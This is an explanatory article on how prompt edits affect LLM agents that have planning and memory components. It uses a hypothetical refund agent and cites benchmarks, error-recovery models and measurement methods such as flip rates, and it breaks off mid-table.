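# Prompt sensitivity in LLM agents with planning and memory components

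## What planning and memory components are, and where their prompts sit

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop, choosing an action and receiving the result until the task ends. The model itself only generates text from a prompt, which is the text it receives in one call. The scaffold, meaning the software and fixed prompts around the model, assembles each prompt and carries out the actions the model requests. Many scaffolds split the work among components, each with its own prompt or function. A planning component breaks the task into steps or chooses the next one. A memory component writes, stores and retrieves text from earlier steps or tasks. An action component calls tools, such as a database search or a payment system, and replies to the user.

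Prompt sensitivity is how much an agent's results or actions change when its prompt changes but the task doesn't, beyond the variation between runs on the same prompt. Prompts change constantly because developers tidy their instructions, customers word the same request differently, and memory components write notes that appear in later prompts. If an agent pays a refund under one wording and refuses it under another, a test on a single wording is a poor guide to what it will do once the prompt changes.

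### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model returns a message.

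Each new prompt in this loop begins with the entire previous prompt. Text added early therefore stays in every later prompt until the conversation nears the model's context limit and Codex replaces the conversation with a condensed version.

Even the first prompt of a Codex session combines text from several sources. OpenAI's server supplies a system message, and the Codex software supplies instructions written for the particular model, unless the user has substituted others. Tool descriptions come from Codex, OpenAI's API and any outside servers the user has connected. Rules about permissions, the user's standing instructions and a note of the agent's working folder follow, and the user's message comes last.

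### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds. The shop's parts resemble those of test environments that researchers have built. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, including one for returning delivered items. The written policy for the retail agent in a successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), requires the agent to identify the customer, to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it, and to deny requests that break the policy. To handle a return in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), the agent similarly authenticates the customer, inspects the order, checks eligibility and then processes the return.

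A customer, Dana, writes: "The kettle from my last order has a cracked lid. Can I get my money back?" The kettle cost $48 and arrived 12 days ago. The shop refunds delivered items within 30 days, to the original payment method, once the customer has confirmed. The correct outcome is a $48 refund to Dana's card.

The scaffold first searches the memory store and finds a note from March: "Returned a lamp, damaged in transit. Refunded to card." The planning component receives this note and Dana's message, then writes a plan to verify Dana's identity, find the order, compare the delivery date with the 30-day rule, state the amount and ask for confirmation, and issue the refund. The action component works through the plan one tool call at a time. After the conversation, the memory component writes a new note about the kettle.

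| Component | Text it receives, and who wrote it | Where its output goes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (retrieval) | Dana's message (Dana); stored notes (the memory component, in earlier conversations) | The prompts of the planning and action components |
| Planning | Shop rules and planner instructions (the developer); Dana's message (Dana); the March note (the memory component) | The action component's prompt |
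| Action | Shop rules (the developer); tool descriptions (the developer or the tool's supplier); Dana's messages (Dana); the March note (the memory component); the plan (the planning component); tool results (the shop's software) | The tools, and Dana |
| Memory (writing) | Memory-writing instructions (the developer); the finished conversation (Dana, the action component and the tools) | The store of notes |

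This division follows a common scheme. *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2023) divides the agents of that period into four modules: a profile, which states the agent's role, plus memory, planning and action. The profile influences memory and planning, and all three influence action. In the refund agent, the profile is a line of the system prompt, the standing text the developer places before everything else: "You are a customer-service agent for a household-goods shop."

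Planning comes in two main styles. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the planning of LLM agents*, distinguish agents that break down the whole task before acting from agents that alternate between planning and acting, one or two subtasks at a time. The refund agent is of the first sort. Its plan stays close to the original request, but a mistake in the plan spoils the run unless some further mechanism corrects it. The alternating style adjusts as results come in, at the risk of drifting from the goal over a long run. Huang and colleagues write planning with memory as a function:

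p = plan(E, g, m; Θ, P)

Here p is the plan, E the environment, g the goal, m the retrieved memory, Θ the model's parameters and P the prompts. The formula lists m and P separately, but in an agent like the shop's, the model receives both as one stretch of text.

Separate planning components are also less common than they were in 2023. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) observes that training has moved some abilities, such as reasoning and tool use, largely into the model, while others still depend heavily on the scaffold. Codex, for example, has a built-in plan tool, briefly described as updating the task plan. In a system like this, a tool description may be all that remains of the planner's prompt, so editing the planner's instructions may mean editing that description.

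### How stored memory becomes prompt text

Hu and colleagues divide memory into three operations. Formation turns raw material, such as tool outputs or partial plans, into candidate entries. Evolution merges these candidates with existing entries, resolving conflicts and discarding entries of little use. Retrieval selects entries for the current step and formats them for the model to read. Some agents retrieve once, at the start of a task, while others retrieve repeatedly.

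Retrieval needs a rule for choosing. Wang and colleagues summarize the usual one as a weighted score:

score = α · recency + β · relevance + γ · importance

The agent recalls the entry with the highest score. Relevance is often measured as the similarity between numerical representations of the query and the entry, and many systems score entries by relevance alone. The wording of Dana's message can therefore affect the plan directly, because the planning component reads the message, and indirectly, because the message helps determine which notes appear beside it.

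In the simplest design, the scaffold writes the retrieved entries straight into the prompt, according to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems. Other systems pass the entries to a planning module first.

Commercial products work in much the same way. In a customer-service example from *Memory tool*, Anthropic's documentation page for developers who build on its Claude models, the model calls the tool to view its memory directory, which holds a file of service guidelines and another of refund policies. It then opens the guidelines, and the developer's application adds the text to the conversation as a tool result. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, loads its main notes without a tool call. Anthropic states that every conversation starts with instruction files that the user writes and the opening part of an index of notes that the model has written for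 itself. Both are plain text that the user can edit.

So changing a memory changes a prompt. If someone at the shop corrects the spelling in the March note, the planning component's next prompt about Dana changes, even though nobody has edited the planner's instructions. The effect can take months to appear. If the developer had reworded the memory-writing instructions in February, the March note would probably read differently, and so would the prompt that later produces the kettle plan.

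### Where an edit can enter

The refund agent has six places where a change of text can get in.

- The user request. Dana could have written "I'd like a refund on the kettle, the lid is cracked."
- The system prompt, which holds the shop's rules. Software can enforce some of them: in τ-bench, a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile produces an error. Other rules exist only as sentences in the policy, and for those the agent depends on the model reading the sentence as its author meant it.
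- The planner instructions, for example "List the checks before any step that moves money."
- The memory-writing instructions. A developer may not have written all of these. When a request includes Anthropic's memory tool, the company's interface automatically adds a paragraph to the system prompt, which instructs the model to look at its memory directory before doing anything else and to record its progress there.
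- The retrieved memory, which can change because someone edits a note, because the memory component writes a new one, or because the search returns a different one.
- The tool descriptions. Outside suppliers write some of these and can change the list of tools in the middle of a conversation.

Software can change a prompt without anyone intending it. Bolin describes a bug in an early version of Codex's support for outside tools that caused the tools to be listed in an inconsistent order. He reports that this wasted computation, because the system cannot reuse earlier work when the prompt is reordered.

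### Three kinds of change

A meaning-preserving edit changes the wording or layout of a prompt but leaves the task and its correct outcome the same. For example, Dana should receive $48 on the card whether the request is "Can I get my money back?" or "I'd like a refund". *AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) applies five such edits to test questions: paraphrasing the whole question, swapping in synonyms, reordering clauses, changing the layout and inserting an irrelevant sentence. Paraphrases need checking because they can easily lose part of the meaning. "Please sort out my kettle", for instance, doesn't specify whether Dana wants a refund or a replacement. Zhang and Guo had a second language model compare each paraphrase and synonym version with the original, and kept only those for which a correct solution would still give the same answer. For the other edits, they used an automatic check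 to confirm that numbers, units and question words were still present.

An information-changing edit removes, adds or falsifies something the agent is told. If the developer changes "30 days" to "10 days" in the shop's rules, the agent should now refuse Dana's request. An agent that refuses is following its instructions, so its change in behavior is not evidence of prompt sensitivity. Deleting the memory component also changes information, because it removes the March note along with the component's prompt.

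An agent's results can vary between runs even when its prompts stay the same. The shop could replay Dana's request twice with identical text throughout and see a refund the first time and a referral to a human colleague the second. Models usually pick each next piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature 0, which should remove this randomness, outputs still vary because rounding and the way servers batch requests also affect them. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks without changing anything between runs. The share of tasks an agent solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. At temperature 0, one agent solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best.

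Customer-service tests show the same thing on a smaller scale. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on 15 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with the same configuration and temperature 0. The agent solved 11 tasks the first time and 13 the second. If someone had reworded the system prompt between the runs, the rewording would have looked like an improvement.

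The mistake is easiest to make when a researcher removes a component to find out what it contributes. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that ranks possible rare diseases for a patient. Its developers removed, one at a time, agents that run only after the ranking is complete and so cannot affect it. The share of patients whose correct diagnosis ranked first still changed by up to 2.4 percentage points, because each run generated a new ranking. The largest change was an increase after the developers removed the agent that writes up the results, which could be misread as evidence that this agent was harming the diagnosis.

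Across six models and 1,140 runs, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that repeated runs mostly called the same tools in the same order but differed in the arguments, the details passed to each tool. These differences did not predict whether a run succeeded on the tasks tested. They may matter more for a refund agent, since one of its arguments is the account that receives the money.

### The claim that components make prompts more fragile

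Wang and colleagues briefly discuss what they call prompt robustness in their survey. Designers add memory and planning modules to make agents behave sensibly, but these modules need more complex prompts to work together. Even minor changes to a language model's prompt can produce substantially different results. Wang and colleagues argue that this problem is more pronounced in agents because "the prompt for one module has the potential to influence others". They add that suitable prompts can differ considerably between models, and offer trial and error by hand or having GPT write the prompts as possible remedies.

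Adding components adds prompt text more or less by definition. One prompt can also influence another, because the refund agent's plan is part of the action component's prompt, so any change to the plan changes that prompt. But an agent may not be more sensitive to small edits than a single call, because it has chances to recover that a single call lacks. If it looks up the wrong order number, the shop's software returns an error and the model can try again. Experiments are needed to determine whether added components make an agent more sensitive, less sensitive or neither.

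Wang and colleagues had no such experiments to cite, so they support the claim that prompts are fragile with two earlier studies, neither of them about agents. In *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*, Zhuo, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how well Codex turned questions into database queries, with one call per question. This Codex is an older code-writing model from OpenAI, not the agent that Bolin describes. It was right 57.14% of the time on a set of geography questions. Accuracy fell to 31.87% after a commercial paraphrasing program reworded the questions and human experts chose the best rewording of each. Typing errors lowered it by only about three points. This is good evidence that a single call can be sensitive to wording, at least for a model of that generation without examples in its prompt. The model became more robust when Zhuo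 and colleagues added examples.

The second citation supports the point less well. *On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* (Gekhman, Oved and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of presenting the earlier conversation to models trained to answer questions about a passage. It tested how well the models coped with less training data, unfamiliar subjects and a history that contained wrong answers. Wrong answers in the history are somewhat like a faulty memory, but they change the information the model receives, and the study did not test small rewordings of a prompt.

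The claim was therefore a conjecture when Wang and colleagues made it, a plausible extension from single prompts to systems of prompts. Testing it would require applying the same meaning-preserving edits to agents with and without planning and memory components, and repeating each run often enough to separate the effect of the edits from chance.

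## Why a small edit can change a whole run

A small edit to the prompt can change an agent's run in four ways. Within one model call, it shifts the probabilities of the next words. Between components, it can produce output that the next component can't read. Over many steps, a different action brings back different results, and stored notes carry the difference into later tasks. These changes don't have to make the outcome worse, because the agent also gets chances to recover.

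### Inside a single call

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible token. Suppose the refund agent's planner is about to write the first token of its plan, and "1" has a probability of 52% and "First" has 48%. If the model always takes the most likely token, a rewording that moves three percentage points from "1" to "First" changes the choice. If the split were 95 to 5, the same shift would not change it. The effect of an edit therefore depends on both how far it moves the probabilities and how close they were before the edit.

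Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of why rewording moves them at all. Each layer of a model turns the prompt into a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer works on. Let h₀ be the hidden state for the original prompt, h₁ the one for the reworded prompt, and Δh the difference between them. Liu and Chu treat the model as a smooth function of the hidden state and use a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by a straight line near a known point:

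log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀) · Δh

Here π(y | h) is the probability that the next token is y, and the gradient ∇ measures how steeply its logarithm changes as the hidden state moves. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then limits the size of the change:

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖Δh‖

If the gradient has length 0.5 and the rewording moves the hidden state by 2, the log probability changes by at most 1, so the probability changes by a factor of at most 2.7. It may not change at all, since the hidden state can move in a direction that doesn't affect this token's probability.

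The limit would be small if a model gave two wordings of a question nearly the same hidden state. Liu and Chu trained an image classifier that does something similar, moving the hidden states of same-class images closer together through most of its layers. They then tested 11 language models of up to 4 billion parameters on 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between wordings grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to offset the growing distance, so the limit rose. Within each family of models, a higher limit was associated with a higher score on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

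Liu and Chu also copied the hidden state from one wording into the model while it processed another, then compared the log probabilities of the correct answer. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap was 2.49 without copying, or about a twelvefold difference in probability. Copying a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the gap to 1.66, and copying three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. This confirms that the difference passes through the hidden state. But the design makes some reduction almost inevitable, because the two computations start from a shared state at that layer and have fewer layers left in which to diverge.

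This explanation is incomplete. A high limit allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one. In these tests, typing errors moved the hidden state further than replacing one to three words did, yet in the database-query experiment by Zhuo and colleagues, typing errors did far less harm than full rewordings. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and the extent of the rewording differed, but the size of the shift is evidently a poor guide to the harm. The mathematics also relies on a first-order expansion, which is accurate only when Δh is small, while the main finding is that Δh becomes large. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors, and they leave generation over many steps to future work.

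A plan runs to dozens or hundreds of tokens, and the model predicts each one from the text before it, including the tokens it has already written. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added a tiny random change to the numerical form of a prompt and had a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model always choose the most likely token. In about 90% of pairs, the altered and unaltered runs produced identical text until one token differed, and then quickly separated. When the researchers limited how far back the model could attend, some pairs never separated, because identical new text filled the attention window before any token differed. Agents like Codex lack this protection because they keep the early text in every later prompt. However, the experiment measured how different the texts became, and two very different texts can both be correct.

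### Between components

Suppose a developer changes the instruction in the refund agent's planner from "List the checks before any step that moves money" to "Before any step that moves money, explain which checks are needed." This is a meaning-preserving edit, but the scaffold contains a parser, code that splits the planner's output into steps by extracting the lines that begin with a number. The model returned five numbered lines under the old instruction, but now it returns a paragraph: "First verify Dana's identity and find the order. Then check that delivery was within 30 days, state the amount, ask for confirmation and issue the refund."

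The paragraph is a good plan, but the parser extracts no steps from it. Depending on how the developer wrote the code, it might report an error and query the planner again, in which case the edit delays the run by a few seconds. It might also pass an empty plan to the action component, which then has to work from the shop rules and Dana's message alone.

A partial match would be worse because it would produce no error. Suppose the model explains the checks in a sentence and then numbers only the last two steps, which are to state the amount and issue the refund. The parser returns a valid two-step plan that omits the checks. The action component may still carry them out, since the shop's rules are in its prompt, but if it follows the plan exactly, it will issue the refund without verifying who is asking.

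Mismatches of this kind are common in agent software. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah et al. (2026) sorted faults by root cause. The largest group, 101 cases or 28.0%, arose when code that required a strict format received loosely structured output from a model or tool. *A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents* (2026) also lists faulty parsing of plans among the causes of wrong actions. Neither study separates faults that followed a rewording from faults that were there from the start. *PlanCompiler* (2026) offers a closer parallel. GPT-4.1 wrote code for data-processing tasks and failed on 98 of them, almost a third. In about 45% of the failures, the code had named a column of counts "total", "frequency" or something similar instead of "count", a difference that a human reader would hardly notice.

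Developers can make the scaffold more tolerant of malformed output. In *GPTNT* (2026), a test in which models cooperate in a bomb-defusing game, the scaffold extracts an action from malformed output when it can. Otherwise, it adds an error message to the model's next prompt.

Components can depend on one another even without a parser. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) built a retail agent for τ-bench that uses four separate model calls to rewrite the customer's query, plan, choose a tool and write the reply. Their failure index averaged 1.87 when the agent's first action was correct and 4.69 when it was wrong. The tool-choosing component caused the most failures, but adding five examples of corrected mistakes to its prompt raised the index by 0.24 with GPT-4o mini and 0.68 with Qwen3-32B, and made almost no difference with Llama 4 Scout.

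Yoon and Kim's Linguistic Contract hypothesis is that later components adapt to the typical errors of earlier ones, so correcting those errors disrupts the later components. Their evidence is a trend across three models, they derived their measure of adaptation from the same analysis that located the fault, and they tested only the agent's first action. They also found that rewriting the component's instructions had roughly no effect. This less prominent result matters more for prompt sensitivity, because rewriting was closer to a meaning-preserving edit than the correction examples, which added information.

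### From step to step

An agent that acts differently also sees different results. Suppose Dana bought another kettle last year. In one version of the plan, the agent looks for "Dana's last order", and in a reworded version it looks for "the kettle order". With the reworded plan, the action component searches by product, and the shop's software returns last year's purchase. The agent checks that purchase's delivery date against the 30-day rule and refuses the refund. Every step after the search is correct given what the agent has seen, so the mistake is hard to detect from inside the run.

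In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) examined how such departures accumulate, using data from a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. In 515 model-task pairs, the model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Lee defined the usual path for a task as the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. After a call to a tool outside that set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to fall outside it too.

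This supports the idea that one departure from the usual path makes further departures more likely, but Lee's other results suggest that the first departure does not determine whether a run fails. Runs that started with the less common tool succeeded 51.3% of the time, about as often as the other runs. Until after the halfway point, successful and failed runs showed no statistically significant difference in how closely they followed the usual path.

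Lee's repeated runs differed only by chance, whereas a reworded system prompt is present in every call and can bias every step in the same direction. Such an edit may matter more than a single unlucky token early in a run. However, some loops shrink differences. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), a small model repeatedly rewrote a sentence. The text settled within 20 to 30 rounds under one kind of prompt but showed no sign of settling under another. That loop had no tools and no task to complete, so the result shows only that the prompt can determine whether repeated rewriting stabilizes the text.

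### From task to task

Without a memory component, the damage ends with the conversation. But an agent that has one may save the note "Kettle outside the 30-day window, refund refused" after turning Dana down. When Dana writes again a week later and includes the order number, the scaffold retrieves the note, and the planning component reads that the matter is closed. Even if the developer has restored the original planner instruction by then, the note is still in memory.

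A false note in an agent's memory is hard to recognize because it looks like any other note. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports that wrong values can survive later updates and reach the answer as apparently valid evidence. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that memory updates typically carried errors between turns more strongly than the conversation did.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes reusing an error from reproducing it. The agent reuses the error if it retrieves the note about Dana's kettle and refuses again. It reproduces the error if the memory component generalizes from the note to a rule, such as "Kettle returns usually fall outside the window". The agent then expects to refuse when it plans later kettle returns, and the memory component draws new rules from the refusals that follow. A correct note can have the opposite effect, as when the March note about the lamp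 gives the planner the same precedent however Dana words the request.

### Weighing errors against recovery

The claim that components multiply errors rests on a simple formula. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that t steps all succeed is p^t. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) states that this formula assumes a constant, independent success rate for each step and a model that never corrects itself. Under those assumptions, an agent that errs on 2% of its steps has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without an error, compared with about 17 steps for an agent that errs on 4%.

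The reply is that agents do correct themselves, because they receive feedback and can replan. A model with two states can represent both positions. At every step the agent is either on track or derailed. If it is on track, it derails with probability e, and if it is derailed, it recovers with probability r. An agent that starts on track is still on track, or back on it, after n steps with probability

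r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

The invented numbers below illustrate the chance of being on track after 50 steps, before and after an edit that doubles e.

| Recovery per step | e = 0.02 | e = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 36% | 13% |
| r = 0.05 | 72% | 56% |
| r = 0.3 | 94% | 88% |

With no recovery, these percentages are also the chances of never derailing, and the edit cuts them by almost two thirds. With r = 0.3, the percentages have settled at the long-run share of time the agent spends on track. The same edit lowers that share by about six percentage points, because an agent with good recovery may still derail often but doesn't stay derailed for long.

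*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a model of the same type, a Markov chain, to records of agent runs, with success and failure as end states. End states matter for the refund agent because later steps may not recover money sent to the wrong account. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) use an illustrative model with three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. They set the error rate at 3% per step and give a contaminated run a 5% chance per step of failing irreversibly. Raising the recovery rate from 0 to 0.25 increases the share of runs that survive 100 steps from about 10% to 64%. However, recovery is a less complete remedy here than in the two-state model. With the recovery rate still at 0.25, doubling the error rate to 6% lowers survival to 43%.

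The disagreement is therefore about how often agents recover, and whether they do so before the harm is permanent. The visibility of an error appears to make a large difference. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite an experiment with faulty tools in which agents reported the problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also report that a coding agent using GPT-4 eventually succeeded in 57.2% of cases after a failed edit, well below its overall rate of 90.5% but far above r = 0. An unreadable plan can produce an explicit error, whereas last year's kettle order and a false note in memory look like valid information.

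Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, contradicting evidence appeared before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. Agents responded in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or another attempt, but never fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief, and the same loop returned in another form. The study can't show how often recovery fails, because runs in which it succeeded would mostly have ended well and so been left out of the sample. A language model also annotated the runs, without a human check of agreement.

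Treating e as constant is another simplification. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after an error. Harder steps late in the run could explain that drop. Sinha and colleagues ruled out this explanation in a simpler task, in which models kept a running sum of numbers they looked up in a list. Wrong answers planted earlier in the conversation made the models less accurate later. Models that reason before answering were not affected, so this cause of rising error rates may no longer apply to agents built on them.

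Errors at different steps are also positively correlated, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which concludes that long tasks must fail far more often than the independent formula, p^t, predicts. Correlation alone doesn't imply this, because if the same number of errors falls in fewer runs, more runs have none. Wang, Wen and colleagues note that dependence between steps can make the success rate either higher or lower than p^t.

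Feedback can offset much of an edit's effect when the resulting mistakes are visible and reversible, but the multiplication formula fits better when they are silent or irreversible. This also makes it hard to predict what an extra component will do. A planning component adds text that may contain errors, which may raise e, and a chance to replan, which may raise r. The theory doesn't establish which effect is larger, or that a given rewording raises e at all.

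### Whether scaffolds inherit the model's faults

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, are more pessimistic about scaffolding. They attribute four "pathologies" to language models. A model keeps no record between calls, its output is partly random, small changes in wording can produce large changes in output, and it interacts with the world only through text. They argue that agents inherit these faults because every part of the scaffold passes through the same model. Memory is additional prompt text, and a tool call begins as generated text. Plans are also text, and they write that "a single contradictory token can unravel the entire plan".

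The paper is mainly about whether an agent remains the same identifiable thing over time, and it treats wording as important largely because wording threatens that continuity. It answers the objection that only performance counts by arguing that instability may have serious consequences in complex, high-stakes planning. It concedes that scaffolding improves reliability, but claims that scaffolding can't eliminate the faults without giving up the breadth that makes language models useful. It contains no experiments.

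The premise fits the refund agent, whose planner reads the March note and Dana's message as one stretch of text. But a system can be more reliable than its parts. A noisy connection can deliver an exact copy of a file if the receiving computer checks each piece and requests the damaged ones again. In the two-state model, inheriting a fault means that e stays above zero, but the agent can still be on track 94% of the time. Perrier and Bennett would also need to show that recovery is weak, but they don't address how often agents recover.

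Scaffolds can remove a particular fault. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) describes a system that restricts a model's output during generation to plans that follow a fixed grammar and vocabulary. Without the restriction, between 4.5% and 24.0% of Llama 3 8B's plans had format or vocabulary errors, depending on the type of task. The restriction lowered this to between 0% and 2.7%, and the remaining errors came from the benchmark's own specifications. Perrier and Bennett could call this an example of the trade-off they describe, since the model loses some freedom, but that loss matters little when the parser can read only one format. The restriction doesn't correct the plan's content, so a correctly formatted plan can still lead the agent to the wrong item.

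## How sensitivity to prompt edits is measured

To measure the effect of an edit, a researcher runs an agent on the same tasks with the original prompt and the edited one, more than once for each prompt. This paired design largely cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks. The repeated runs show how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

For the refund agent, the developer could collect 100 past requests with known correct outcomes and run them twice with each version of the planner's instructions. Everything else has to stay the same, including the contents of memory at the start of each run, because notes saved during the first run would change the prompts in the second. *AgentAssay* (2026), which presents a method for testing agents, recommends changing only one component at a time so that testers can attribute any difference to it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*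 (2026) adds that testers need to use a fixed model version for repeated runs, or record that the provider doesn't offer one.

### Scoring the outcomes

The simplest measure is the accuracy ratio:

R = min(Acc_edited / Acc_original, 1)

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores robustness to rewording using accuracy (Acc), the share of tasks the agent solves. A second measure is the flip rate, the share of tasks whose outcome changes between two runs, from success to failure or the reverse.

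In a hypothetical example, the refund agent solves 70 of the 100 requests in its first run. The developer then runs the original prompt again and also tries a paraphrase.

| Second run | Newly solved | Newly failed | Total solved | Accuracy ratio | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt again | 6 | 6 | 70 | 1.00 | 12% |
| Paraphrase | 8 | 12 | 66 | 0.94 | 20% |

A fifth of the customers would have had a different result with the paraphrase, even though the ratio of 0.94 looks like a small loss. Most of these changes would probably have appeared without the paraphrase, since a plain rerun flips 12 outcomes. The remaining 8 percentage points may be due to the wording.

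The ratio doesn't show whether a paraphrase changed which requests were solved, because gains and losses cancel. A paraphrase that solved 12 new requests but failed 12 that the original prompt had solved would still score 1. Capping the ratio at 1 also hides improvements and biases the average downward. If the original prompt solved 70 requests and two reruns of it solved 66 and 74, the capped ratios would be 0.94 and 1.00, which average 0.97 even though the prompt had not changed.

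In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out in average accuracy, even in single model calls. They paraphrased questions from four test sets and gave them to 13 models. Average accuracy changed by at most 7.3 percentage points. In one case, a small Qwen3 model was equally accurate on the original questions and by majority vote across the paraphrases, but the two methods differed on whether it was correct for 23% of questions. They used settings meant to make the output deterministic but did not subtract the disagreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, so some of the difference may be run-to-run variation.

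They also report two accuracies that show whether rewording changes which questions a model gets right: the share it gets right under every wording and the share it gets right under at least one. In the refund example, these are 58% and 78%. The first is more useful to a shop that can't control how its customers write.

One hundred tasks are too few to tell whether the paraphrase had an effect on average. If it had none, a split at least as uneven as 12 losses to 8 gains would still occur about half the time. The excess flip rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 18 points if the two flip rates are treated as independent. With 400 tasks and the same rates, the interval would be about 3 to 13 points. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend a power analysis, which calculates in advance how many runs a study needs to detect an effect of the expected size.

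### Choosing the baseline

Rerunning only the original prompt can give a misleading excess flip rate. For example, an agent might solve a request half the time under the original wording and every time under the paraphrase. Two runs of the original then disagree half the time, and so do a run of the original and a run of the paraphrase. The excess flip rate, which is the difference between these two rates, is zero even though the paraphrase doubled the chance of success.

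Rerunning both prompts solves this problem. Let p be the chance of solving a task under the original prompt and q the chance under the edited one. If runs are independent, the expected flip rates are:

- original against edited: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
- original against original: 2p(1 − p)
- edited against edited: 2q(1 − q)

Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves (p − q)², which is zero only if the edit doesn't change the chance of success. In the case above, it is 0.25.

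If the paraphrase in the 100-task example also flips 12 outcomes when rerun, the excess of 8 points is an estimate of the average (p − q)² across tasks, where p and q are a task's chances of success under the original prompt and the paraphrase. The same excess would result if 8 tasks switched between always succeeding and always failing, or if the chance of success moved by 50 points on 32 tasks. Distinguishing these cases would require more runs of each task.

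The baseline must also be on the same scale as the effect. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 150 tool-calling tasks. They ran the tasks ten times with the original requests and five times with each of four light edits, such as collapsing spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools. Accuracy barely changed. They report that the edits produced 11 to 58 times as much variation as reruns, and conclude that extra reruns are not worthwhile.

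That comparison exaggerates the difference. The rerun figure describes variation in the overall score, while the figure for the edits describes variation on individual tasks, and an average over 150 tasks naturally varies much less than a single task. The appendix to the paper also gives rerun variation for individual tasks. When average accuracy hardly changes, squaring these standard deviations gives approximate flip rates:

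| Model | Flips between reruns | Flips between edited versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The edits added two to three percentage points of flips for two of the models and no measurable increase for the third. These tasks needed only one round of tool calls, and reruns were nearly identical. In longer runs, random variation has more steps to affect, so the rerun baseline matters more.

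When an edit changes the information in a prompt, its effect can be compared with that of a paraphrase. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model's answer flipped in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing a single sentence flipped 14.1% of answers. The difference between the two rates was too small to distinguish from chance, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence of sensitivity to gender. For their main tests, they had a language model write paraphrases that altered about as large a share of the text as the edit under study. They then reexamined an earlier benchmark that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect beyond that of a paraphrase.

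An experiment that makes the March note in the refund agent's memory false therefore needs two controls. Reruns with the true note measure how much the agent's behavior varies by chance, and runs with a reworded but still true note measure how much it changes with wording. Any change beyond what these controls show is the effect of the false information.

### Comparing the actions

Two runs can reach the same outcome by different routes. Researchers usually reduce each trajectory to a list of action types, such as "find order" or "issue refund", and compare the lists in two ways.

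Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each action occurs. Let P and Q be the shares of each action in the two runs, and let M be their average:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The distance between two runs' action frequencies is 0 when both runs use every action in the same proportion and 1 when they have no actions in common. It ignores order. Levenshtein distance, which takes order into account, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one run's list of actions into the other's. Dividing it by the length of the longer list puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

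The table compares three runs of the refund agent with a run that verifies the customer, finds the order, reads the rules and issues the refund.

| Difference from the first run | JSD | Levenshtein |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the rules before finding the order | 0 | 0.50 |
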